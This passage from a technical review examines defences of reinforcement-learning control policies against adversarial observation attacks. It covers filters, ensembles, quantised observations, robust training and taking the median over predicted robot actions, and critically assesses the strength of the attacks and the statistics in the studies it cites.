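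On the highway, clipping cut the SAC score to about 0.31. A car that keeps its lane has an almost constant sideways position, so the filter would hide the first part of every steering movement. Clipping barely affected the DQN car, which does not steer for itself.

A related defence in the same benchmark did even more damage. It replaces each observation it flags as suspicious with the last one it accepted. With this defence, the DQN lander scored about −2.0, equivalent to a return near −550, and the highway SAC policy scored between 0.15 and 0.17. This is probably because the detector flagged ordinary movement, which left the policy acting on the same outdated observation until the detector accepted a new one.

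The library's documentation makes it somewhat less clear what the researchers tested. The package page by Mohan and colleagues gives the clipping limits in standard deviations and lists a filter based on principal components in place of the detector. However, the measured losses rule out a standard-deviation filter with a short window that includes the current reading, because it would almost never clip anything.

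### How strong the attacks were

RoAd-RL gives the attack the current observation and the policy but not the filter, so none of its results cover an attacker that knows about the filter. The attack computes its gradient at the raw observation, while the policy acts on the filtered one, so even a filter that removes no error can make the attack fail. This may partly explain the SAC lander's recovery, and an attacker that knew about the filter could adjust for it.

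The projected gradient descent attack was also limited by its step size. It took ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so from an unperturbed start it could use the full budget only if every step pointed the same way. This may be why it harmed the DQN lander less than the one-step fast gradient attack did: the lander scored 0.848 under projected gradient descent and 0.793 under the fast gradient attack. Mohan and colleagues propose instead that one step is enough to cross a sensitive decision boundary, but that explains only why the fast gradient attack works, not why projected gradient descent works less well.

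For SAC, the fast gradient attack was weaker than random noise. Another defence in the benchmark, the low-noise form of randomised smoothing discussed in the previous section, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the observation. In eight dimensions, this noise has a typical length of 0.028, close to the attack's average budget of 0.025, weighted as in the score. The noise lowered the SAC lander's score from 0.967 to 0.827, while the attack had lowered it by only 0.033. An attack that does less harm than noise of about the same size is badly aimed, so withstanding it is weak evidence that a filter works.

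The noise also failed as a defence. It lowered the score in all six LunarLander tests with DQN or SAC, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as partly mitigating the attacks. It had almost no effect in the highway tests.

The Euclidean budgets for SAC are also smaller than they look. An attacker who spreads a length of 0.05 evenly over the 25 numbers in a highway observation changes each by only 0.01. This may partly explain the apparent robustness of the highway SAC policy. It does not undermine the estimate of how much performance the filters lose without an attack, because a harmless attack helps that estimate.

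A filter that works against simple attacks can do poorly against a stronger one. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tested a spatial median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, on policies for Pong, a game with scores from −21 to 21. The filter limited the damage from simple attacks such as the fast gradient method. Under the paper's own attack, in which each perturbation depends on the ones before it, a DQN policy with the filter scored 2.97. Under the same attack, a defence that reconstructs the image with a generative model kept scores at 13 to 14.

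### How much the scores can bear

Each score in RoAd-RL comes from a single trained policy. The three random seeds change the starting conditions of the episodes, but not the training. Two policies that learn the same task equally well can differ in how sharply they react to errors, so the scores do not distinguish the effect of an algorithm from chance variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues, by comparison, trained with five seeds.

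The table has no error bars either. As a rough guide, suppose the returns of individual flights have a standard deviation of 100 points, half the difference between the bonus for landing safely and the penalty for crashing. The standard error of the difference between two scores would then be about 0.025. The SAC lander's gain of 0.162 from averaging would be more than six standard errors, and the losses from rounding and clipping would be larger. The DQN lander's gain of 0.012 under the fast gradient attack would be only about half a standard error, too small to distinguish from chance.

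Results from two of the six policies are not useful for judging filters. The first is the PPO lander, which Mohan and colleagues describe as performing near a random baseline. Under attack, its score rose to between 1.28 and 1.47 without a filter and to as much as 1.76 with rounding. They rightly warn against treating this as robustness, since a small disturbance can help a policy that flies badly.

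The same policy scored about −16.6 with clipping, far below any other, probably because its clean return was close to zero. For example, if its return with clipping was −500, its clean return would have been only 30. Its best average return in training was 122, so it must have either done much worse than that in the evaluation or fallen to extremely low returns with the filter.

The PPO car scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, including those with the detector that ruined the SAC car's performance. This policy probably issues the same command, or the same sequence of commands, whatever it observes. Because the benchmark reuses its random seeds, the traffic would then be identical in every run, and neither attacks nor filters would change the return. The DQN car's scores all lie between 0.911 and 1.001, which suggests that it too depends little on the details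 of its observations.

That leaves three policies, two landers and one car, that respond clearly to the filters. Their results show that a filter added only at test time can reduce performance far more than an attack does. These results can't rank the average and the median in general, because the benchmark used different windows for the two filters and tested only one setting of each. A comparison at equal lag, with both windows at three and then both at five, would show directly how they rank.

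### Averaging three different front ends

Filters can also run in parallel. An earlier study, *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025), passed each attacked observation through three filters and gave the policy the average of their outputs. All three use only the current observation, so averaging them adds no lag.

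The first front end adds small random noise. The second is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input, trained on 5,000 observations of normal driving. The third uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which normal observations vary most and discards the rest. The policy was a deep Q-network (DQN) that drove a car, the attack was the fast gradient method, and each result covers 100 episodes. In a second task, the car has to deal with merging traffic.

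| Condition | Highway reward | Highway collision rate | Merge reward | Merge collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no front end | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no front end | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Attack, noise | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| Attack, autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| Attack, principal components | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Attack, average of all three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

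On the highway, each front end alone recovered at most 5% of the lost reward, while their average recovered about half. In the merge task, the average recovered 95%. The variation between episodes is too small to explain these gaps.

It may look odd that averaging three poor corrections gives a good one. Let the true observation be s and the attack δ. The noise front end outputs s + δ + n, where n is the noise, and the other two output s + a and s + p, where a and p are whatever errors remain after reconstruction. The error of the average is

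(δ + n + a + p)/3.

The averaged error is never longer than the mean length of the three separate errors, and it is much shorter if they point in different directions. If the autoencoder and the principal components each removed the attack but introduced unrelated errors, only a third of δ would remain and the new errors would partly cancel. If δ passed through all three front ends unchanged, averaging would not reduce it.

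Mohan and colleagues similarly hypothesise that each front end contributes something the others lack, but they did not test this by removing one front end at a time. Averaging only the autoencoder and principal-component front ends would be an informative comparison, because the noise front end passes the attack on in full.

As printed, the noise formula also clips every number to the range from 0 to 1. The simulator's normalised observations include negative values, such as the relative speed of a slower car, which the formula would set to zero. If the code did the same, this front end discarded information as well as adding noise, so its poor results are weak evidence about the effect of noise alone.

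The study also reports no run with the front ends on and the attack off, so it is unknown how much, if at all, they reduce performance on clean observations. An autoencoder trained on normal driving might distort a rare but real emergency, such as a car cutting in, because its training data contain few examples. The resulting errors could be too infrequent to noticeably change the average reward over ordinary traffic.

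These results differ sharply from those in RoAd-RL. In 2025, the fast gradient attack cut a DQN car's highway reward by 81%. In 2026, the same type of attack reduced the score of a newly trained DQN car in the same simulator by 3%. The 2025 paper does not give its attack budget, which may have been much larger. The policies also differed, since the earlier one earned 30.63 without an attack and the later one averaged no more than 19.1 in training. We can't tell whether the ensemble or the temporal filters would protect a car better until someone tests both on the same car at the same budgets.

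The 2025 paper tested only the fast gradient attack, which leaves most of the threat untested. It lists projected gradient descent, a stronger optimisation attack and attacks prepared on a different policy as future work, along with other learning algorithms. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning would be another test. The fast gradient attack also computed its perturbation against the policy without the defences. An informed attacker could compute gradients through the autoencoder and the principal components, both of which are differentiable, average over the random noise, and look for a perturbation that still works after all three.

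## Experiments on policies trained with quantised observations

In the RoAd-RL benchmark, 4-bit rounding harmed the DQN and SAC landers more than the attacks did, but those policies had trained on exact readings. In 2024, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology published two studies of policies trained on quantised observations. The per-feature study, *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), uses a separate learned set of levels for each number in the observation. In the whole-state study, the source of the value-loss bound given earlier, Luu and colleagues compare uniform rounding with a method that replaces the entire observation at once.

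### Learned codebooks

Uniform rounding spaces its levels evenly, regardless of where the readings fall. A codebook is a list of permitted values that the program learns from data, and quantisation replaces each input with the nearest entry.

In the per-feature study, every number in a robot's observation has its own codebook of 8 or 16 entries. During training, each entry moves towards the mean of the recent readings closest to it. For example, an entry at 2.0 whose closest recent readings are 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5 moves towards 2.3. Entries therefore gather where readings are common.

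The readings change as the policy improves, because a robot that keeps falling over produces different ones from a robot that walks. Luu and colleagues therefore multiply each codebook update by

λ = (mean of |Q| over the current batch) / α,

where Q is the estimated future reward and α is a constant, 30 for Hopper and 60 for the other robots. The levels move slowly while the robot earns little and faster once it does well. With a fixed rate, clean performance at the end of training was worse on Walker2d and Ant. The absolute value in the formula is questionable for Reacher, a simulated arm whose rewards are negative. There, |Q| tends to shrink as the policy improves, so the levels would move fastest when the policy is worst.

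The whole-state study uses K-means, a standard algorithm that divides the observed states into K clusters and represents each cluster by its average, the centroid. The policy receives the centroid nearest to the observation instead of the observation itself. The centroids keep changing during training and stay fixed afterwards.

These codebooks have 100,000 centroids for Walker2d, 300,000 for Inverted Pendulum, and 500,000 for Ant and Hopper. Training on Inverted Pendulum lasted only 200,000 steps, so its codebook has more centroids than there were training observations. The method is therefore closer to looking up the most similar state from training than to coarse rounding.

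Replacing each observation with the nearest centroid in a codebook restricts the attacker much more than uniform rounding does. On Ant, with a rounding step of 0.05 and a budget of 0.15, an attacker can choose among at least six levels for each of the 111 numbers in an observation. That gives more than 10⁸⁶ combinations, most of them unlike anything the robot would produce. The codebook allows at most 500,000 combinations, all close to states from training. If a number never changed during training, it has the same value in every centroid, so tampering with it cannot change which centroid is nearest.

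### Results against attackers unaware of the rounding

Luu and colleagues trained SAC policies without an attacker on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They tested each policy against random noise, three gradient-based attacks and PA-AD, an attack by Sun and colleagues that combines reinforcement learning with gradients. Each result averages five training runs of 50 episodes. The table gives the return without an attack and then under PA-AD.

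| Task | Budget | Plain SAC | Uniform rounding | Whole-state codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 6859 → −962 | 6543 → 899 | 4785 → 4569 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3476 → 1028 | 3516 → 1774 | 3253 → 2997 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 6242 → 1782 | 6266 → 5968 | 5455 → 5211 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.30 | 1000 → 188 | 1000 → 789 | 1000 → 703 |
| Reacher | 1.00 | −3.7 → −21.4 | −3.8 → −17.3 | −4.5 → −14.1 |

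Uniform rounding barely reduced the return when there was no attack. Under attack, it preserved 95% of the clean return on Walker2d but only 14% on Ant.

The attack on Ant reduced the codebook policy's return by less than 5%, but its return without an attack was 30% below that of plain SAC. The corresponding gap was 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper. On these figures, the codebook policy has a higher average return than plain SAC on Ant only if an attacker is active in more than about 27% of episodes. Average return may be the wrong measure for a real machine, though, since an operator who mainly fears a crash might accept a permanently slower robot.

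Other attacks were stronger than PA-AD on Inverted Pendulum and Reacher. Robust Sarsa, a gradient attack that uses a reward estimate trained for attacking, brought plain SAC down to 89 on Inverted Pendulum. Another gradient attack reached −32.3 on Reacher. An attacker that plans ahead, as PA-AD does, should do at least as well as one that doesn't, so PA-AD had probably not found the best attack on either task.

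### Attackers who know the rounding

The unaware attackers computed their gradients on raw readings, which these policies had never received in training, so the gradients may have pointed the wrong way. Luu and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with the quantisation step included in the attacker's calculation.

The experiments also included two denoisers, autoencoders trained after the policy to reconstruct the true observation from an attacked one. The denoisers improved on plain SAC by about 25% on average against unaware attackers, but by only about 5% against informed attackers, because a denoiser is itself a neural network and the attacker can compute gradients through it. Against informed attackers, the gain from uniform rounding fell from 31% to about 20%, and the gain from the codebook fell from 55% to about 50%.

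These averages include the clean returns and the returns under random noise, so they give little information about the worst case. The Ant task also raises the codebook's figure. Over the other four tasks, the codebook's gain against informed attackers was about 35%.

The next table gives the lowest return under any attack in either round of testing. It includes both rounds because an attacker who knows about a filter can still ignore it.

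| Task | Plain SAC | Uniform rounding | Whole-state codebook | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −962 | 719 | 4103 | −154 |
| Hopper | 1028 | 1521 | 2369 | 1176 |
| Walker2d | 1782 | 4019 | 4823 | 3011 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 89 | 223 | 597 | 248 |
| Reacher | −32.3 | −27.4 | −19.0 | −23.1 |

Uniform rounding did worst on Ant and Inverted Pendulum, where it kept 11% and 22% of its clean return. The budget on these tasks is three and six times the rounding step, respectively, so by the earlier arithmetic rounding should give little protection. On Walker2d, where the budget is half a step, rounding kept 64%, but its return varied a lot between training runs (standard deviation 1,558), so the codebook's lead there is uncertain.

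Although these two denoisers failed, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that newer defences based on diffusion models can mitigate budget-limited attacks even when the budget is large. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise in many small steps.

### Were the informed attacks strong enough?

Because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, the informed attackers used the straight-through method, which applies the rounding when computing the policy's action but ignores it when computing the gradient. Suppose a reading of 0.42 rounds to 0.4, and the gradient at 0.4 indicates that a higher value would harm the policy. The attacker raises the reading, and once it passes 0.45 the policy receives 0.5.

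This works reasonably well for uniform rounding, where pushing an observation in one direction moves it to the next level in that direction. With a codebook, the same push may leave the nearest centroid unchanged, or move the observation to a centroid where the policy acts well.

One of the attacks, Action Diff, has a more basic problem. It searches for the false observation that changes the policy's action probabilities most. If the false observation has the same nearest centroid as the true one, the probabilities are identical, so their difference is zero, its lowest possible value, and the gradient is also zero. The search then has no direction to move in and stays at that centroid, unless it happens to start near another one.

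The results fit this explanation. Under the informed Action Diff attack, the codebook policies scored 4699 on Ant and 5560 on Walker2d, about the same as with no attack. The informed version did less damage than the unaware one on four of the five tasks, which should not happen if the informed attack is well designed. Across all four optimised attacks, the informed version did less damage in 6 of 20 cases. Some of the differences are within the noise, but on Reacher the codebook policy scored −15.8 against the informed Action Diff attack and −19.0 against the unaware one.

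The Hopper figures for uniform rounding are also odd, because the return under Action Diff is 2620 with a standard deviation of 695 in both rounds. Either someone copied the result across or the second attack did not actually include the rounding.

PA-AD did more damage on all five tasks when it was given the codebook, so its results are more convincing. But Sun and colleagues' original design uses gradients to find each perturbation, so PA-AD may share some of the weakness. An attacker trained to output the false observation directly would not have this problem.

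On some tasks, an attacker could do without gradients. On Hopper, the rounding step is 0.15 and the budget is 0.075, so each of the 11 numbers in an observation can take at most two levels. That leaves at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible observations, and a program could try them all at every step and pick the one that leads to the lowest estimated reward. With a codebook, the attacker would first have to find out which centroids are within reach. Standard software can check this by solving a set of linear inequalities for each centroid, which are linear because the squared terms cancel when two distances are compared. Until someone runs such a search, the codebook's return of 4103 on Ant is only an upper limit on its worst-case return.

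### Separate levels for each feature

In the per-feature study, Luu and colleagues used weaker tests. They attacked the same five robots with random noise and two gradient attacks, but did not separately test an informed attacker. They scored the return on a scale of 0 to 100 and averaged it over a range of budgets.

Learned quantisation levels raised the score by an average of 11 points over plain SAC and 5 over uniform rounding. The largest gain was on Inverted Pendulum, where the score rose from 72.5 to 95.3. When policies learned from a fixed dataset instead of by trial and error, the average gain across three robots was only about 4 points. Luu and colleagues suggest that levels learned from a dataset may not suit the states that the finished policy visits.

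They also tested image-based policies on two Atari games, quantising each pixel to one of four learned levels. The table shows Freeway scores under projected gradient descent attacks. RADIAL is a robust training method that reduces an upper bound on the policy's loss under attack.

| Policy | No attack | Budget 3/255 | Budget 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DQN, uniform rounding | 33.2 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
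| DQN, learned levels | 33.5 | 32.9 | 28.1 |
| RADIAL | 33.4 | 33.4 | 28.5 |
| RADIAL, learned levels | 33.9 | 33.2 | 32.4 |

Rounding suits images much better than it suits the robots' readings. Four evenly spaced levels are 85 shades of grey apart, so a perturbation budget of 3 shades can move only about 7% of pixels to a different level if their values are spread evenly. For the robots, the budget was always at least half the gap between levels.

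Luu and colleagues conclude from the Atari results that learned levels work better than uniform ones. On Freeway the difference is at most 0.3 points, well below the standard errors, so the data show only that both kinds of rounding work.

On Pong, the policy with learned levels scored the maximum of 21.0 without an attack. Under an attack with a budget of 10/255, it scored −20.3, close to the minimum of −21. If pixel values were spread evenly, that budget could move about 24% of them to a different quantisation level.

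Per-feature codebooks added 5% to the training time. The whole-state codebook raised it on Ant from 5.3 to 10.5 hours per million steps and made the finished policy 20% slower to run. Uniform rounding added 2% to the training time and barely slowed the finished policy.

### Why rounding works better when the policy trains with it

In the whole-state study, only the policy receives rounded observations during training. The networks that estimate future reward, which are used to evaluate the policy's actions, receive exact ones. If two heights round to the same level, the policy must output the same action probabilities for both, and training favours the probabilities that do best on average over the two. A policy trained on exact readings is not optimised under this constraint.

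Later work supports the idea that policies can learn to act on very coarse readings. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, trained SAC policies for small, low-power chips, rounding both the observations and the numbers inside the network. On Ant and Walker2d, 3 bits per reading (eight levels) were enough to match full-precision policies to within one standard deviation, while HalfCheetah needed 8 bits.

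The number of levels therefore cannot fully explain the SAC lander's loss with 4 bits in RoAd-RL. Training with quantised observations is one difference between the two experiments, and the range the levels cover may be another. Kresse and Lampert set the range from the readings that occurred and then let training adjust it. The RoAd-RL filter may have used the simulator's wider declared limits.

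The quantised policies also matched or beat the full-precision ones under strong random noise. Kresse and Lampert suggest this is because two nearly identical states sometimes round to different levels, so a policy has to behave consistently across neighbouring levels to earn a high return. This consistency should also help against an attacker who pushes readings across a rounding boundary, but they didn't test one. They also rounded the network's internal numbers, so the robustness to noise may not come from quantising the observations.

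Training a policy on rounded observations gives little protection if the rounding step is too small. Hopper policies that Luu and colleagues trained with a step of 0.05 were about as vulnerable as policies trained with plain SAC. Very large steps sharply reduced clean performance.

Neither study by Luu's group applied the same rounding to a policy trained without it, so the benefit of training with rounding is still only inferred from different experiments. A direct test would train the LunarLander policy with and without 4-bit rounding, then test each version with rounding levels set from the simulator's limits and with levels set from recorded flights.

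### Comparison and combination with robust training

Robust training changes how the policy learns rather than the observations it receives. SA, a method by Zhang and colleagues, penalises the policy for acting differently on nearby observations. In the per-feature study, adding learned levels to SA raised the average score by about 3 points, compared with 11 points when they were added to plain SAC.

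Combining the two defences can also give a lower score than using either alone. On Inverted Pendulum, under the attack that seeks the action with the lowest estimated reward, learned levels alone scored 95.0, SA alone scored 62.5, and the two together scored 59.8.

The whole-state study compared the codebook with robust training (SA) on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Their average returns were almost equal, at 4216 for the codebook and 4196 for SA, but the two methods differed on Ant. SA's clean return of 6626 fell to 1021 under the strongest attack, whereas the codebook's fell from 4785 to 4103. On Hopper and Walker2d, the two had similar worst returns, and SA had higher clean returns.

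A third method in the comparison, PA-ATLA, trains the policy against a learned attacker. It averaged 3824, but this lower average may reflect the underlying algorithm. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), earlier work had shown such training only for algorithms like PPO, which learn from fresh experience, and not for algorithms like SAC, which reuse old experience.

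All these returns might fall under better-tuned attacks. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested every robust policy against 2,328 attackers with different settings, which took about 1,382 processor-hours per policy and task. On Walker2d, with the same budget of 0.05, their SA policy's return fell from 6129 to 401, while the SA policy in the whole-state study never fell below 4505. Andam and colleagues trained with PPO instead of SAC, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody has tested a codebook policy against this many attackers.

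As of 2026, robust training offers partial protection. Under the strongest attack, the score of the best new method that Andam and colleagues tested on Walker2d fell from 5585 to 4644, and the same method's score on Hopper fell from 2617 to 1487. Chen and colleagues found that the lead of robust methods over standard ones shrank from 10.3 to 5.1 points on a normalised scale as disturbances of all kinds grew. In small tasks, Venkatesh and colleagues traced most of the protection of one such method to a worst-case search at test time rather than to the training.

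## Mean against median when only some predictions are corrupted

In the RoAd-RL benchmark, averaging usually protected the landers better than taking the median. Jiang found the opposite in a September 2026 study of simulated robot arms, where replacing an average with a median raised the success rate in one experiment from 0.335 to 0.675. The most important difference is that Jiang's attacker corrupted only some of the values in each average or median, whereas the RoAd-RL attacks changed every observation.

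The study also applies the median at a different place. It combines the policy's outputs, not the sensor readings that go into the policy.

### Several predictions of one action

Many robot policies that learn from human demonstrations respond to each observation with a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first few actions and then queries the policy again, so successive chunks overlap. In Jiang's main setting, the robot queries the policy every two steps, and each chunk covers 15 steps. Step 100 therefore has eight predictions, from the queries at steps 86, 88 and so on up to 100. Step 101 has seven, because the chunk from step 86 ends at step 100.

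*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced temporal ensembling, in which the robot executes a weighted average of these predictions:

action = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−m·i).

With eight predictions and Jiang's value of m, 0.01, the smallest weight is 93% of the largest, so the weighted average is nearly an ordinary average. Jiang's alternative takes the median of each number in the action separately and changes nothing else.

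The mean and median work the same way on predictions as on sensor readings because both are calculated from just a list of numbers, such as seven height readings or seven proposed gripper heights.

Combining the predictions doesn't add lag in the way that a moving average or median filter on sensor readings does, because all the predictions refer to the same moment. The older predictions are based on older observations, but the policy has already tried to allow for the movement since then. Without an attack, the mean and the median had identical success rates in five of Jiang's eight configurations. In the other three, using the median changed the success rate by −0.04, +0.02 and +0.07, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

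Errors can also be larger when the filter is applied to the policy's predictions instead of its observations. An attacker with a budget of 0.03 can change each observed value by at most 0.03, but that small change to a camera image can produce a very different prediction. A median is best at removing such large outliers.

Temporal ensembling does not suit every robot. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that averaging overlapping predictions made them more accurate on robomimic, the set of tasks used in most of Jiang's experiments. But in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) found that it did poorly on 12 fast simulated tasks, such as throwing and catching, even without an attacker or any computing delay. On a real two-armed robot with an extra delay of 100 milliseconds, it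 made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the protective stop.

Black and colleagues explain the poor simulated results by noting that "averages of valid actions are not necessarily valid". Suppose four predictions steer a gripper one unit above an obstacle and three steer it one unit below. The mean is 0.14, which steers the gripper almost straight at the obstacle, while the median is 1, which clears it. With four predictions on each side, the median is 0 and the gripper hits the obstacle. Some robots discard the overlapping predictions instead of combining them, so there is no set of predictions to take a median of.

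### Limits on size and limits on number

A guarantee against attack has to assume some limit on the attacker. It can limit the size of the perturbations, as policy smoothing does by limiting their combined length over an episode, or it can limit how many inputs the attacker corrupts and allow changes of any size. Jiang calls the first type of guarantee metric and the second combinatorial.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved a guarantee for image classifiers that holds when only a limited number of pixels are changed. Their method removes random pixels instead of adding noise to all of them. For more than half the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they proved that changing eight or fewer pixels would not alter the classification. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed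 Learning*, used a coordinate-wise median to train a model across many computers, some of which may send arbitrary messages.

A guarantee for perturbations of limited size does not imply one for a limited number of corrupted frames, nor does the second imply the first. A single blank camera frame exceeds a typical size limit, and an imperceptible change to every frame exceeds any useful limit on the number of corrupted frames.

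If q of M predictions are corrupt and 2q < M, the median stays within the range of the clean predictions. This extends the earlier argument for five readings. At least one of the q + 1 smallest predictions is clean, and so is at least one of the q + 1 largest. The median lies between positions q + 1 and M − q in the sorted list, so it lies between those two clean values.

The median is guaranteed to stay within the range of the clean predictions only if more than half of the predictions are clean. If four of eight are clean, at 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the attacker sets the other four to 1,000, the median is the average of 13 and 1,000, or 506.5.

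Jiang measured how often each method left the clean range. In the 53,704 time steps where at least one prediction but fewer than half were corrupt, the median never left it. The theorem guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the code was correct. The results for the mean are more informative, since it left the range in 81% to 93% of these steps, depending on the task and the amount of corruption.

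When exactly half the predictions were corrupt, the median fell outside the range in 71% to 84% of steps. With more than half corrupt, both the mean and the median fell outside it almost every time, but the median was typically 2 to 15 range-widths beyond it and the mean 4 to 42. The median can therefore still help when its guarantee no longer holds.

### Attacks in bursts

Jiang mainly tested diffusion policies, which generate each chunk with a diffusion model. In three of the tasks, a simulated arm lifts a cube, moves a can into a bin or places a square nut on a peg. In the fourth, PushT, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target.

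The attacker used 200 steps of projected gradient descent to change each number in an observation by up to 0.03. In the main setting, it attacked only a burst of consecutive queries in every seven. The attack maximised the policy's loss, not the error in the mean or the median. Jiang ran both methods from the same random seeds, so they can be compared episode by episode. The table gives success rates for two tasks with a query every two steps.

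| Task | Corrupt queries in every seven | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 2 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Can | 3 | 0.335 | 0.675 |
| Can | 4 | 0.220 | 0.300 |
| Can | 5 | 0.080 | 0.140 |
| Square nut | 2 | 0.860 | 0.900 |
| Square nut | 3 | 0.670 | 0.840 |
| Square nut | 4 | 0.410 | 0.600 |
| Square nut | 5 | 0.380 | 0.380 |

The second row shows the study's largest gain for a diffusion policy, measured over 200 pairs of episodes. The median alone succeeded in 78 pairs, the mean alone in 10, both in 57 and neither in 55.

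The median was never worse than the mean across the 25 combinations of configuration and corruption level, and it was significantly better in 15 after correction for multiple comparisons. The individual figures are rough, because most combinations had only 50 episodes and repeating one combination on the same seeds changed its result by 0.08. The consistency across tasks is stronger evidence, although the cube task adds nothing to it because both methods succeeded in every episode.

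The median helped even with few predictions per step. When the robot queried the policy only every four steps, each step had three or four predictions. With one query in three corrupt, the median raised success on the can task from 0.32 to 0.56.

In a separate comparison on the can task, the median gave a success rate of 0.88, while the mean gave 0.60 with either equal or exponential weights, so the median's gain does not come from dropping the weights. The medoid, which selects the whole prediction closest to all the others, scored 0.94, but larger tests found no significant difference between the median and the medoid. A practical advantage of the medoid is that the executed action is always one the policy predicted. This is almost never true of the median, because it can take the height from one prediction and the sideways position from another.

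The guarantee covers only the combined action, so the policy can still fail at the task. Jiang repeated the test with ACT, the type of policy for which the 2023 paper introduced temporal ensembling. Under the full 200-step attack, the success rate fell to zero with both the mean and the median. When the attack lasted only 20 steps and corrupted two of every seven queries, the policy succeeded in 1% of episodes with the mean and 59.5% with the median. The failures may occur because even the clean predictions become poor or widely scattered once earlier errors have moved the arm somewhere unfamiliar.

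### Blank camera frames

A faulty camera can corrupt a few queries without any attacker. Jiang simulated a camera driver that returns an all-black image when a frame arrives late. With two blank queries in every seven, success on the can task fell from 1.00 to 0.510 with the mean, but was 0.690 with the median. With three blank queries, success was 0.120 with the mean and 0.185 with the median. With four, both methods failed every time.

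The median recovered 37% of the loss from two blank queries, compared with at least 75% under the gradient attack at the same density. According to Jiang, this is because a policy that cannot see often proposes a wrong but moderate action, which a median cannot reject because it lies inside the range of the clean predictions. Yin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in distributed learning, where faulty messages with moderate values are hard to detect but can still do significant damage.

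Other camera faults mattered less. With the mean, a single outdated frame, motion blur, partial obstruction or a camera that froze for the whole burst each lowered success by at most 0.08, so there was little to gain from using the median instead.

All these results come from one author's simulations. The interval between queries was constant within each run, but on a real robot it can vary with computing time.

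### Stronger attacks

A defence may look good only because the attack was weak, so Jiang increased the attack on the can task from 50 optimisation steps to 200 and then 500, with two of every seven queries corrupted. The share of lost success that the median recovered stayed roughly constant, at 82%, 75% and 78%.

The attacks' actual strength increased much less than their number of steps. With the mean, success fell from 0.78 at 50 steps to about 0.6 at 200, and did not fall further at 500. None of these attacks targeted the median.

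Jiang contrasts this result with a defence that retrains the policy's image-processing network to react less to an adversarial patch, a printed-style pattern in the scene. On the can task, the retrained network recovered 44% of the loss from a published patch, but only 7% after the attacker optimised the patch with a larger step size. Jiang interprets this as a weakness of defences that limit the response to a perturbation. But unlike the median, retraining came with no proof. A proven limit on size, such as the one by Kumar and colleagues for policy smoothing, also holds however well the attacker optimises within the budget. The comparison therefore favours proven defences over unproven ones, but doesn't show that limiting the number of corrupted predictions is better than limiting size.

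Jiang tested the freedom that the guarantee leaves by simulating an attacker who could set the corrupt predictions directly and move the median anywhere within the range of the clean predictions. One version of the attacker moved the median as far as possible at each step independently, while the other pushed it in the same direction over successive steps.

| Task | Corrupt queries in every seven | Each step separately | Same direction over time |
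|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 2 | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| Can | 3 | 0.955 | 0.880 |
| Square nut | 3 | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| Square nut | 4 | 0.840 | 0.760 |

Neither version made the robot fail in most episodes, but the steady push did more harm in every row. On the square nut with three corrupt queries, success with the median was 0.650 under the steady push, compared with 0.840 under the gradient attack. Steady errors also did the most harm in the lane-keeping example.

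Success with the median could fall below these figures. At steps where half or more of the predictions were corrupt, a real attacker could have gone outside the clean range, but the simulated attacker stayed within it. Such steps can occur with three corrupt queries in every seven, because a step with eight predictions sometimes has four corrupt ones. This helps explain why the gradient attack did more damage on the can task, where it cut success to 0.675. An attacker that learned when to push, and in which direction, might also do better than either version.

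Some error is unavoidable when part of the data is false. Yin and colleagues proved that, for a standard class of distributed learning problems, every method has an error that grows at least in proportion to the share of faulty computers.

### A common offset

The median works only if the corrupt predictions differ from the clean ones. As with sensor readings, an offset common to all the predictions shifts the mean, the median and the medoid by its full amount. Jiang proves that such an offset, however large, also cannot be detected with any measure of disagreement that is unaffected by a common shift.

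A patch fixed in the scene comes close to this case because it looks much the same in every image. Jiang added a published patch to the simulated camera images. The mean and the median each succeeded in 19% of episodes, and only three of 200 pairs of episodes ended differently.

The lack of disagreement also causes failure detectors that compare overlapping predictions to miss failures. Jiang tested two of them, TIDE and ACC, with alarm thresholds set by each method's own rule. When a patch reduced the policy's success rate to 4%, TIDE never raised an alarm and ACC raised one in 2% of episodes.

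An attack on every query does not always produce a common offset. When Jiang attacked every query with a separately optimised perturbation, the errors pointed in similar directions but differed in size. On the can task, the policy failed in every episode, but both detectors raised an alarm in 98% of them. Disagreement between predictions can therefore reveal a persistent attack even when too few clean predictions remain for the median's guarantee to hold.

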